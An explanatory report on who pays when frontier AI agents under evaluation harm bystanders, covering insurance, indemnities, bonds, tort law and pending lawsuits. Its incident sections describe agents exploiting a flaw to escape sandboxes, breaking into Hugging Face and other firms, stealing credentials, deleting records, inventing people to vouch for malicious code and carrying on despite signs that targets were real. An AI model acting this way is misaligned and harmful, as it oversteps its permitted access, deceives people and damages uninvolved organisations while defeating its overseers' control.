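# Insurance, indemnities and bonds for frontier AI agent evaluations

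## How can testing an AI agent harm bystanders?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They test their models heavily before releasing them, and a test of what a model can do or how it behaves is called an evaluation. In 2026, agents in several evaluations reached computers outside the test and damaged the security of organisations that had no part in it. Such an event is called an evaluation accident. A bystander is a person or organisation that is harmed in an evaluation accident and has no contract with the lab or whoever ran the test.

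Insurance, indemnities and bonds are old ways to settle in advance who pays for a loss. Whether they could make a lab pay for its evaluation accidents depends on what caused the accidents, what they cost, and whether the victims noticed. Some did not, which complicates any compensation scheme.

### Why labs test with the safeguards off

The best-documented accidents came from cybersecurity evaluations. A common format is capture-the-flag, in which the tester hides secret information (the flag) on a machine in a made-up network and tells the agent to break in and fetch it. ExploitGym, an evaluation that OpenAI uses, has 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to confine the effects of its actions.

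A lab can run such a test itself or bring in an outside evaluator, a company, non-profit or public body that builds or runs evaluations. Irregular, a private testing company, has built cybersecurity exercises for several labs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several labs, sometimes without the protections that ordinary customers cannot remove.

Those protections include separate filters, called classifiers, that block activity that looks like hacking, as well as standing instructions and monitoring that steer the model away from harm. They get in the way of a test of raw capability, because a tester who leaves them on learns how good the filters are but little about the model itself. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the most its models could do, so that it could decide what protections a release would need. AISI's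 *Incident Report* gives a similar reason. AISI wanted to know what the models could achieve under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, so it also gave them open internet access.

When an agent is tested without the usual safeguards, containment is almost the only protection for bystanders. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), such testing is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". OpenAI later found in preliminary experiments that its models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to under one percent of its earlier rate when they ran with the software and instructions of a commercial product. A good safety record among paying customers is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a test.

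### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells in a safeguarded version, on the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. The agents had no direct route to the internet, but they made one by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, and from 8 July they were working on the open web. Their tasks were hard, and some were perhaps impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages to one another. The agents looked for answers, and Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, was a plausible place to find them.

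According to the account OpenAI published in late August, agents ran code on 41 processing workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service between 11 and 13 July. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure. They also copied some private evaluation data into public datasets. None of this helped the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of them already had the flag, and that many carried on for days because they had guessed wrong about how the grading worked.

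Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own monitoring. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the agents' last action to 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. Three days later the company told the public that an autonomous agent had broken in, but it could not tell whose agent it was. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, prompted by an alert about its own systems. On 20 July, twelve days after the agents had reached the internet and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, the two companies compared stolen credentials and found that they matched.

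On 21 July OpenAI (2026) credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but by late August the company had published a less favourable account that listed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet without permission during training runs. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July heavy agent activity knocked the supporting software offline. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but the agents escaped again the next day. An underwriter would see that the escape took ingenuity, but also that there were several ordinary chances to prevent it.

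Hugging Face was the main bystander, but smaller ones were affected too. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read. The August report describes how agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the break-in. The customer had left the application, a test exercise, open to the internet without a password. Modal's own platform was unharmed.

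### A connection left open by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records, Anthropic began a review on 23 July of 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Within two days it had found six runs in which a model broke into the systems of one of three organisations. The models did not need to escape the test environment, because the test machines had a live internet connection. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

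The losses differed considerably between runs. In four of the six, the model attacked the same company, whose name happened to match that of the fictional target, and took credentials and data from its live database. In another run, the model put harmful software online for about an hour, and it ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, the model broke into a company's web application and stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real.

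No alarm from any of these cases had reached Anthropic. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to the company, objecting to the delay of roughly three months.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the count to seven runs and the longest delay to about seven months. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and the company found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic also reported in September that, in the worst of the original incidents, the model had downloaded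 user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning kept treating real systems as part of the exercise. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers replayed the run that put harmful software online and edited the evidence in front of the model to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults in its models, biased reasoning and recklessness, in addition to the open connection. Whoever configured the connection should pay if it was the whole cause, but the lab that trained the model should pay part of the bill if the model was also reckless. METR has agreed to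 investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

Other labs had used the same evaluator. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave it internet access. According to reporting by The Information, carried by The News, the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and it had altered the victim's internal systems. Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, reported that Meta was still investigating and would publish more once it had established the facts. It remains unclear who noticed the intrusion and how long that took.

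OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real one. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a running list of these accidents, quotes reporting that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during a test run by Irregular. Google had known since July but disclosed the intrusions only in September, after a newspaper asked. It said it had seen no need for public disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it found that the company was real.

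Accidents at four labs involved the same supplier. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the risk that a single cause produces losses under many policies at once. Most of the labs blamed a misconfigured connection, an ordinary fault that a check before the test would have caught.

### A connection open on purpose

AISI's accident had a different origin. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity challenge, which it ran 122 times across seven models between 25 and 28 July. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol.

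In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the change. AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant. It also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models improved.

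Accidents occurred in six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and in ten of AISI's 122, or about one in twelve. The two rates are hard to compare directly, since many of Anthropic's runs presumably had no live connection and all of AISI's did. Anthropic later rebuilt a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Accidents are rare when containment holds and common when it fails, so an average over all evaluations would mislead anyone pricing the next one.

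Some of the year's other incidents did not involve evaluations. Agents that OpenAI was training left thousands of messages for one another on public wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found unauthorised edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries that it attributed to OpenAI's agents. In June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got into nonpublic files on an Australian government statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database, although officials knew of no personal Medicare information that it had reached. It makes no difference to the affected organisation whether the lab was training the model or testing it, but a contract that covers "evaluations" might not cover harm caused during training.

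### What a bystander loses

Hugging Face had the most costs to report, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes them most fully. It lists outside forensic specialists, rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, a report to the police, and staff working around the clock. The company also promised to contact any customer or partner whose data the intrusion had affected, and apologised for the disruption. A claims handler would sort a bystander's costs into five categories.

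Investigation comes first and is hard to avoid, because an organisation can't know that nothing is missing until it looks. Wikimedia had to run its own inquiry to establish that most of what it had suffered was clutter. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work through, and used AI to do in hours what it says would usually take days. Repair covers rebuilding machines and replacing passwords and keys, including many that the intruder may never have touched. Notification means telling customers, partners and regulators. Lost business is the income lost while systems are down or staff are busy elsewhere, plus any customers who leave.

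Leaked data causes the least predictable harm. A stolen credential may never do any damage, or it may let in a second intruder months later. People whose personal records are leaked can also bring claims. In the Hugging Face case, some of the data was test material. A private test permanently loses much of its value once its contents are public, because models can then be trained on the answers.

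The first-hand accounts give no money figure for any of the five accidents. The only large sum in circulation is what Hugging Face asked of OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported in late July that the company had requested computing capacity worth $100 million and complete records of what the agents did, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither. Hugging Face's chief executive was not suing at the time (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). Nothing published shows whether the request was above or below the company's actual loss. A lawsuit followed in September, but its main request was for a court order to prevent a repeat. OpenAI called the suit without merit. An insurer looking for a loss history could date these accidents but would find almost no dollar amounts for the losses.

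### Who bears the cost

When an activity imposes a cost on outsiders who neither agreed to it nor were paid for it, economists call that cost an externality. Factory smoke is the textbook example. If the factory has to pay for the damage, it internalizes the cost, which means it bears the cost and therefore considers it when deciding how much smoke to make.

Suppose, for example, that better isolation for a test would cost a lab $200,000 and cut the chance of a $10 million loss to bystanders from 5% to 1%. The expected saving is 4% of $10 million, or $400,000, so the isolation is worth buying for society as a whole. But a lab that expects to pay for none of the damage would bear the $200,000 expense and get none of the saving. More generally, isolation that costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *d* is worth buying for the lab when *s* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where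 *s* is the share of the loss that the lab expects to bear. In this example, the lab would have to expect to bear more than half of the loss.

Even without a claim for damages, *s* is not zero. OpenAI had to rebuild parts of its own infrastructure, stopped training the research model involved, and delayed other training runs. It said its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which is a serious loss for a lab in a race. But OpenAI suffered most of these losses because the accident came to light. Anthropic might have lost nothing from its April intrusions if it had not gone looking for them.

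Insurance, indemnities and bonds each change who pays for a loss. For example, a payroll company might lose $10 million when a lab's agent breaks in during a test. This example assumes that the law makes the lab liable, which is far from settled.

An insurer agrees to pay specified losses in return for a premium. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, and third-party cover, which the lab needs here, pays for its liability to others. Suppose the lab's policy has a retention of $1 million (the amount the lab must pay first) and a limit of $5 million (the most the insurer will pay). For a $10 million loss, the lab pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $5 million, and the lab pays the last $4 million. The lab therefore pays $5 million in total, plus its premiums.

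An indemnity is a contractual promise by one party to pay another party's losses or liabilities. Suppose an outside evaluator built the test and promised to indemnify the lab for faults in it. The lab pays the payroll company $10 million and can then claim that amount from the evaluator, but a small testing firm may not have that much. The payroll company is not a party to this contract, so it normally cannot enforce it.

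A surety bond is a guarantor's promise to pay if the bonded party does not. If a lab with a $10 million bond fails to compensate the payroll company, the guarantor, known as the surety, pays the company in full and then seeks repayment from the lab. A solvent lab therefore still bears the whole $10 million, plus the fee for the bond. If the lab has gone bankrupt, the surety takes the loss, so it has good reason to examine the lab's finances before signing.

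## Who is legally responsible for the harm?

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so if a lab is not liable for a harm, its insurer pays nothing, however high the policy limit. For example, if a lab's agent breaks into a payroll company's systems, the company needs a valid legal claim against the lab before it can benefit from the lab's policy.

In the United States, that claim would fall mainly under tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for harm, which vary by state. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models, and the lawsuits over the 2026 accidents are only a few months old, so lawyers are mostly predicting how judges will rule.

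### A negligence claim, step by step

Most tort cases rest on negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. The payroll company would have to prove that the lab owed it a duty of care, that the lab breached the duty, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates harm of that kind.

Duty is the easiest step to establish if the agent damaged property. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the bystander didn't need a contract with the lab. In one of their hypothetical cases, which closely resembles the events of 2026, researchers testing a model's capabilities prompt it to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. Van der Merwe and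 colleagues thought it plausible that the company would be liable.

A court decides whether the lab breached its duty by asking what a reasonable lab would have done. Under a well-known test that Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke adrift in New York Harbor, skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. A lab that skipped the $200,000 isolation in the earlier example would fail this test, because the expected saving was twice the cost. Such figures are rarely available in real cases, so courts rely heavily on industry custom instead. But customs for testing AI agents are still forming, which makes carelessness harder to prove, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

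*Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), on the UK Human Rights Blog, which a group of London barristers publishes, suggests that OpenAI may not have been negligent if it could not reasonably have spotted the flaw its agents exploited. The post is about English law, but an American defence lawyer would probably make the same argument. But OpenAI had other warnings in May and June, so a jury could accept that nobody knew about the flaw and still ask why testing resumed on 7 July. The argument also gets weaker with each accident, since a lab that has read about the Hugging Face incident can hardly call the next escape unforeseeable.

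To prove causation, the bystander must connect its loss to the lab's carelessness. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, and some other victims had noticed nothing. Without the labs' own disclosures, these victims might never have had anyone to sue. A lab might also argue that the agent's own choice was the real cause of the harm. California has barred that defence since 1 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that, under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI cannot escape liability by showing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

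Plaintiffs may be able to prove fault without explaining a model's inner workings. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence cases. If a model's behaviour closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong, the case would go to the jury without further proof that the developer was careless. Breaking into a stranger's database would surely qualify, but the proposal does not yet bind any court.

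### Purely financial loss

Many bystanders' claims would fail at the last step. US courts generally refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss without injury to the claimant or damage to its property. Judges worry that such liability would have no clear limit, because one accident can reduce the income of thousands of businesses. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents out of the area. The gas company did not owe the businesses their lost income because the leak had not damaged their property.

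If an agent only copies the payroll company's files, it may not damage anything. The company still has to hire investigators and notify its customers, and it loses some of them. It could spend $10 million and recover none of it in a negligence claim. If the agent also deleted records, the company could argue that its property was damaged and claim the resulting costs as well, although courts disagree about whether data is property for this purpose. In most of the 2026 break-ins, agents took credentials and data, and they deleted or altered something in only a few.

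This rule can remove the incentive that liability is supposed to create. A lab that expects judges to dismiss most financial claims would have little reason to spend the $200,000 on isolation.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. There is a good case for this. A bystander loses as much when a model takes files as when a human thief takes them, but the human's theft is a deliberate wrong, for which the law compensates financial loss far more readily.

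### Hacking laws and intent

Computer-crime statutes seem to offer a way around the problem because they cover costs that bystanders can't avoid. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), lets some victims sue for the cost of responding to an intrusion and assessing the damage. California's equivalent covers money spent on checking whether an intruder altered anything.

But legislators wrote these laws for human intruders who know what they are doing. The CFAA generally requires intentional access, and it rules out civil claims for negligent software design. The California statute applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access or causes it. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the CFAA would probably have prohibited the agents' conduct if a human had acted the same way. However, no individual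 directed the agents, and it is unclear how the law applies without one. The firm sees a similar gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, whose basic offence requires a person to intend unauthorised access. Carelessly releasing a system that then hacks someone may therefore not be an offence.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September in a case that tests the reach of the California statute. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding the truth). LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to switch off cyber safeguards and to set agents tasks that they could not solve as intended. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must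 still prove what people at the company knew.

### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took all reasonable care. US courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. When deciding whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is, and how valuable it is to society.

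*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that advanced AI should count as an ultrahazardous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into systems and that no safeguard is perfect, so even a careful developer leaves other people's computers in some danger. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, admits that the argument "isn't a slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally reserved the ultrahazardous doctrine for activities that threaten physical harm.

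Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would go further. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, 2027), he combines strict liability with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. He wants a lab to pay for both the accident that happened and the much larger disaster its conduct risked.

In the isolation example, strict liability would shift the risk that remains after isolation from the bystander to the lab. Without isolation, the lab faces a 5% chance of a $10 million bill under either negligence or strict liability, an expected cost of $500,000. Isolation costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of an accident to 1%, an expected loss of $100,000. Under negligence, the careful lab pays only for the isolation, and the bystander bears the remaining risk. Under strict liability, the lab bears that risk too, for an expected total of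 $300,000. The lab buys the isolation in both cases, provided that the court judges reasonable care correctly and awards the full loss, but strict liability adds $100,000 to its expected cost of running the test.

English law has its own version of the idea in *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided in the 1860s. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's colliery. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not known that the shafts connected. Lord Blackburn's rule applied to people who keep something on their land that is "likely to do mischief if it escapes". UK Human Rights Blog points out that an agent in a sandbox fits those words well, but later judges limited the rule to isolated escapes from land that cause a foreseeable type of harm.

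According to the blog, English judges are unlikely to revive the rule for AI, because most of the reported accidents could support a negligence claim. Trespass to goods, the wrong of interfering with someone's property, might cover some of the rest. In *Al-Masarir v Saudi Arabia* (2026) the High Court held Saudi Arabia liable on that basis for putting spyware on a critic's phones. The infection was deliberate, though, and no English case has yet dealt with an unintended intrusion into a database.

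### The case against it

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main liability rule for frontier AI. He argues that it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and that it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. Evaluations can bring such benefits, because what a lab learns about a dangerous model can protect people who never pay for the test. A rule that makes the lab pay for all the harm but gives it no credit for this benefit could lead to too little testing. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that current law makes strict liability unlikely if courts see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

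The accidents also fit negligence better than Porcaro's argument suggests. The case for calling an activity abnormally dangerous depends on serious risk remaining after everyone has taken reasonable care. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, reasonable care would have meant checking the internet connection. OpenAI's first escape is a stronger example for Porcaro because it happened through an unknown flaw. Strict liability would only remove the need to prove carelessness, so a bystander with purely financial losses could still recover nothing unless courts or legislators also changed the rule on such losses.

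### When an outside evaluator made the mistake

Several of the accidents happened in exercises that Irregular had built for a lab. A business that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence, although US courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work. The bystander would therefore also try to show that the lab itself was careless, for example by not checking the connection or by testing a model it knew was prone to reckless actions. The evaluator would reply that the lab had trained the model and switched off the safeguards.

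Courts in most states would assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the bystander can receive a share too. The Modal customer that left its application open without a password would probably have any damages reduced for that reason.

Suppose a jury blames the evaluator for 60% of the payroll company's $10 million loss and the lab for 40%, but the evaluator has only $1 million. How much the payroll company can recover depends on whether liability is joint and several or several only.

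| | Evaluator pays | Lab pays | Payroll company is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1 million | $9 million | no loss |
| Several-only liability | $1 million | $4 million | $5 million loss |

Under joint and several liability, the company can collect the whole sum from either defendant. If the lab pays, it can then ask the evaluator for the $5 million it paid on the evaluator's behalf, but the evaluator has no money left. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the company, rather than the lab, bears the loss when the evaluator can't pay. States apply different rules. California keeps joint liability for financial damages but has ended it for harms such as pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant generally owes more than its own share only if it was more than half to blame.

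The choice between joint and several-only liability affects which evaluator a lab hires. Under several-only liability, a lab that gives its riskiest work to a small firm with few assets can leave bystanders with part of the loss. Joint liability gives the lab a reason to check that the firm is competent and can pay. Porcaro favours joint liability and would apply it to hosting providers and model users. The lab and evaluator can redistribute the final cost between themselves by contract, but that contract doesn't bind the bystander.

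### Liability in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market or enters service after 9 December 2026. It makes some claims easier to prove. A defendant facing a plausible claim must disclose relevant evidence, and a court can presume parts of the claimant's case if the defendant refuses or the product obviously malfunctioned.

Even so, the directive offers almost nothing to a company such as Hugging Face, because only consumers can use it, as UK Human Rights Blog notes. An individual whose personal data leaked from a bystander's systems would also struggle to use it if the model was unreleased. A lab testing a model in private has not placed it on the market, and it would be hard to argue that the test puts the model into service.

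A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have given similar help with proof to claimants other than consumers, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for a replacement, prompted partly by harm during testing. For now a business must rely on national law, which varies. French courts are fairly open to claims for purely financial loss, while the main German negligence provision protects only listed interests, such as health and property.

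The EU's AI Act regulates developers, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers these tests. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such testing outside the Act. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A regulator could argue that a test becomes real-world testing once it breaks into live systems. The labs could answer that the phrase refers to planned trials and that they had meant to stay in a simulation. OpenAI's position is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than for its internal research model. Even if the Act applies, its main penalty is a fine, which goes to public authorities rather than bystanders.

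### Lawsuits and bills so far

More than a dozen US state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that the community shares, and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices.

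Bonta's complaint suggests there are many more bystanders than the public accounts had shown. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

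Neither this suit nor LASST's is a claim for a bystander's losses. LASST wants a court order against further unauthorised access. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any related profits. In addition, he wants a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI and far less than the $100 million in computing capacity that Hugging Face requested. The penalty could be much higher if the court counted each misled user as a separate violation.

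The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that act on their own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Members of Congress have responded with several bills. One from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue developers (first reported by Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

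The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, comes closest to addressing the bystander's problem. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, had test accidents in mind when she complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A bystander's lawyer would want the final text to cover purely financial loss, because otherwise the new liability could exclude most of the bystander's losses. Congress has not passed the draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

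## Would existing insurance policies pay?

If a lab's agent breaks into the payroll company during a test, copies customer files and deletes some records, the company will probably turn to its own insurer first. Its claim would not depend on the lab being liable, and a lawsuit could take years.

Businesses buy insurance in separate lines, each with a trigger, the kind of event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that a single AI event can trigger several policies at once. A lab may have the opposite problem after an evaluation accident, because each insurer can argue that another policy should cover the loss.

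### The bystander's cyber policy

Of the payroll company's policies, its cyber policy is the most likely to pay. According to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), such policies cover outside investigators, system repairs, legal costs and lost income, which is usually the largest part of a claim. Hugging Face reported many of the same kinds of cost. Cover is usually triggered by a security event, such as unauthorised access to the policyholder's computers.

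Cyber policies may not count an AI agent as an attacker. Rosanes argues in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current wordings require either an unauthorised human or malicious code deployed by a human attacker, and that OpenAI's agents don't clearly meet either definition. But Serene Davis, global head of cyber at the insurer QBE, told Reuters that if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident, the losses still fall within a cyber policy.

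QBE's reading is more convincing for a case like Hugging Face's. An insurer that refused the claim would have to persuade a court that taking credentials and running code on live servers is not unauthorised access when no human carries it out. US courts generally read ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, so this argument would probably fail unless the policy clearly referred to human attackers.

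The claim is weaker when the agent did not have to bypass any security controls. The Modal customer had left its application online without a password, and an insurer could argue that nobody had restricted access to it. Wikimedia regarded the agents' edits to its sites as unauthorised, but anyone can edit most wiki pages. The volunteer who rejected malicious code from AISI's agent lost some time but suffered no security event.

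Insurers do dispute whether an event triggers cover. Garlick's *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* mentions a recent dispute over a data breach at UK Biobank, a health research database, in which this was the main question. Even an accepted claim can leave part of the loss uninsured. Cyber policies commonly exclude the lost value of trade secrets, so a company whose private test questions leaked might recover the cost of the investigation but not the value of the test.

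### How the bystander's insurer can pursue the lab

Through subrogation, an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. For example, when a driver hits a parked car, the owner's insurer pays for the repair and then bills the driver. Without subrogation, the lab could end up paying nothing, because a bystander whose insurer has already paid has little reason to sue.

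If the payroll company loses $10 million and its cyber policy has a retention of $500,000 and a limit of $5 million, the company pays the first $500,000, its insurer pays the next $5 million, and the company pays the last $4.5 million. The company and its insurer have each lost $5 million before anyone seeks compensation from the lab.

| Outcome of the claim against the lab | Payroll company bears | Its insurer bears | Lab bears |
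|---|---|---|---|
| The claim fails | $5 million | $5 million | nothing |
| The lab settles for $6 million | nothing | $4 million | $6 million |
| The lab pays in full | nothing | nothing | $10 million |

The settlement row assumes that the payroll company recovers its whole loss before the insurer takes a share. That is the default rule in many US states, but a policy can often change it.

The insurer gets no better claim than the payroll company had, so if a court would dismiss the company's lawsuit because the loss was purely financial, it would dismiss the insurer's too. The insurer also has to know whose agent did the damage, which Hugging Face did not know at first.

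But an insurer has lawyers and no need to stay on good terms with the lab. Hugging Face's chief executive said in the summer that he was not suing OpenAI, but an insurer that had paid the company's claim might have decided otherwise. Policyholders must normally protect the insurer's right to sue. If Hugging Face had accepted $100 million in computing capacity and dropped all its claims against OpenAI without asking its insurer, it could have put its cover at risk.

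### The lab's cyber and technology policies

If the payroll company or its insurer sues, the lab will turn to its own policies, which are a poorer fit than the bystander's. Rosanes points out that standard cyber policies commonly cover AI-enabled attacks on the policyholder, but often exclude or fail to address harm that the policyholder's own AI does to others.

The first-party part of a lab's cyber policy could pay for the lab's own investigation and repairs, but a claim could be difficult because the lab itself put the agent on its network. Claims Journal describes a similar case, in which a company lets an agent into its systems to fix security weaknesses and the agent exploits one and exposes sensitive data. That case involves no hacker, and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) begins with an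 example from ordinary business use, in which a coding agent deleted live databases at PocketOS Software in April.

OpenAI could argue that its agents exceeded their permission when they broke out of the sandbox. Anthropic would find that harder to argue, because its agents used a connection that the test machines already had. But none of the bystanders had given the agents permission to access their systems, so the same accident could trigger a bystander's cyber policy but not the lab's.

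The third-party part of a cyber policy covers claims that follow a failure of the policyholder's security. Many policies cover harmful code that spreads from the policyholder's network to someone else's, and a lab could argue that an escaped agent is much the same. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of the AI insurance firm Armilla AI, told Reuters that some losses from agents will "absolutely" fall within cyber policies. He thought cases were harder when there was no conventional attacker or, potentially, no unauthorised use of credentials.

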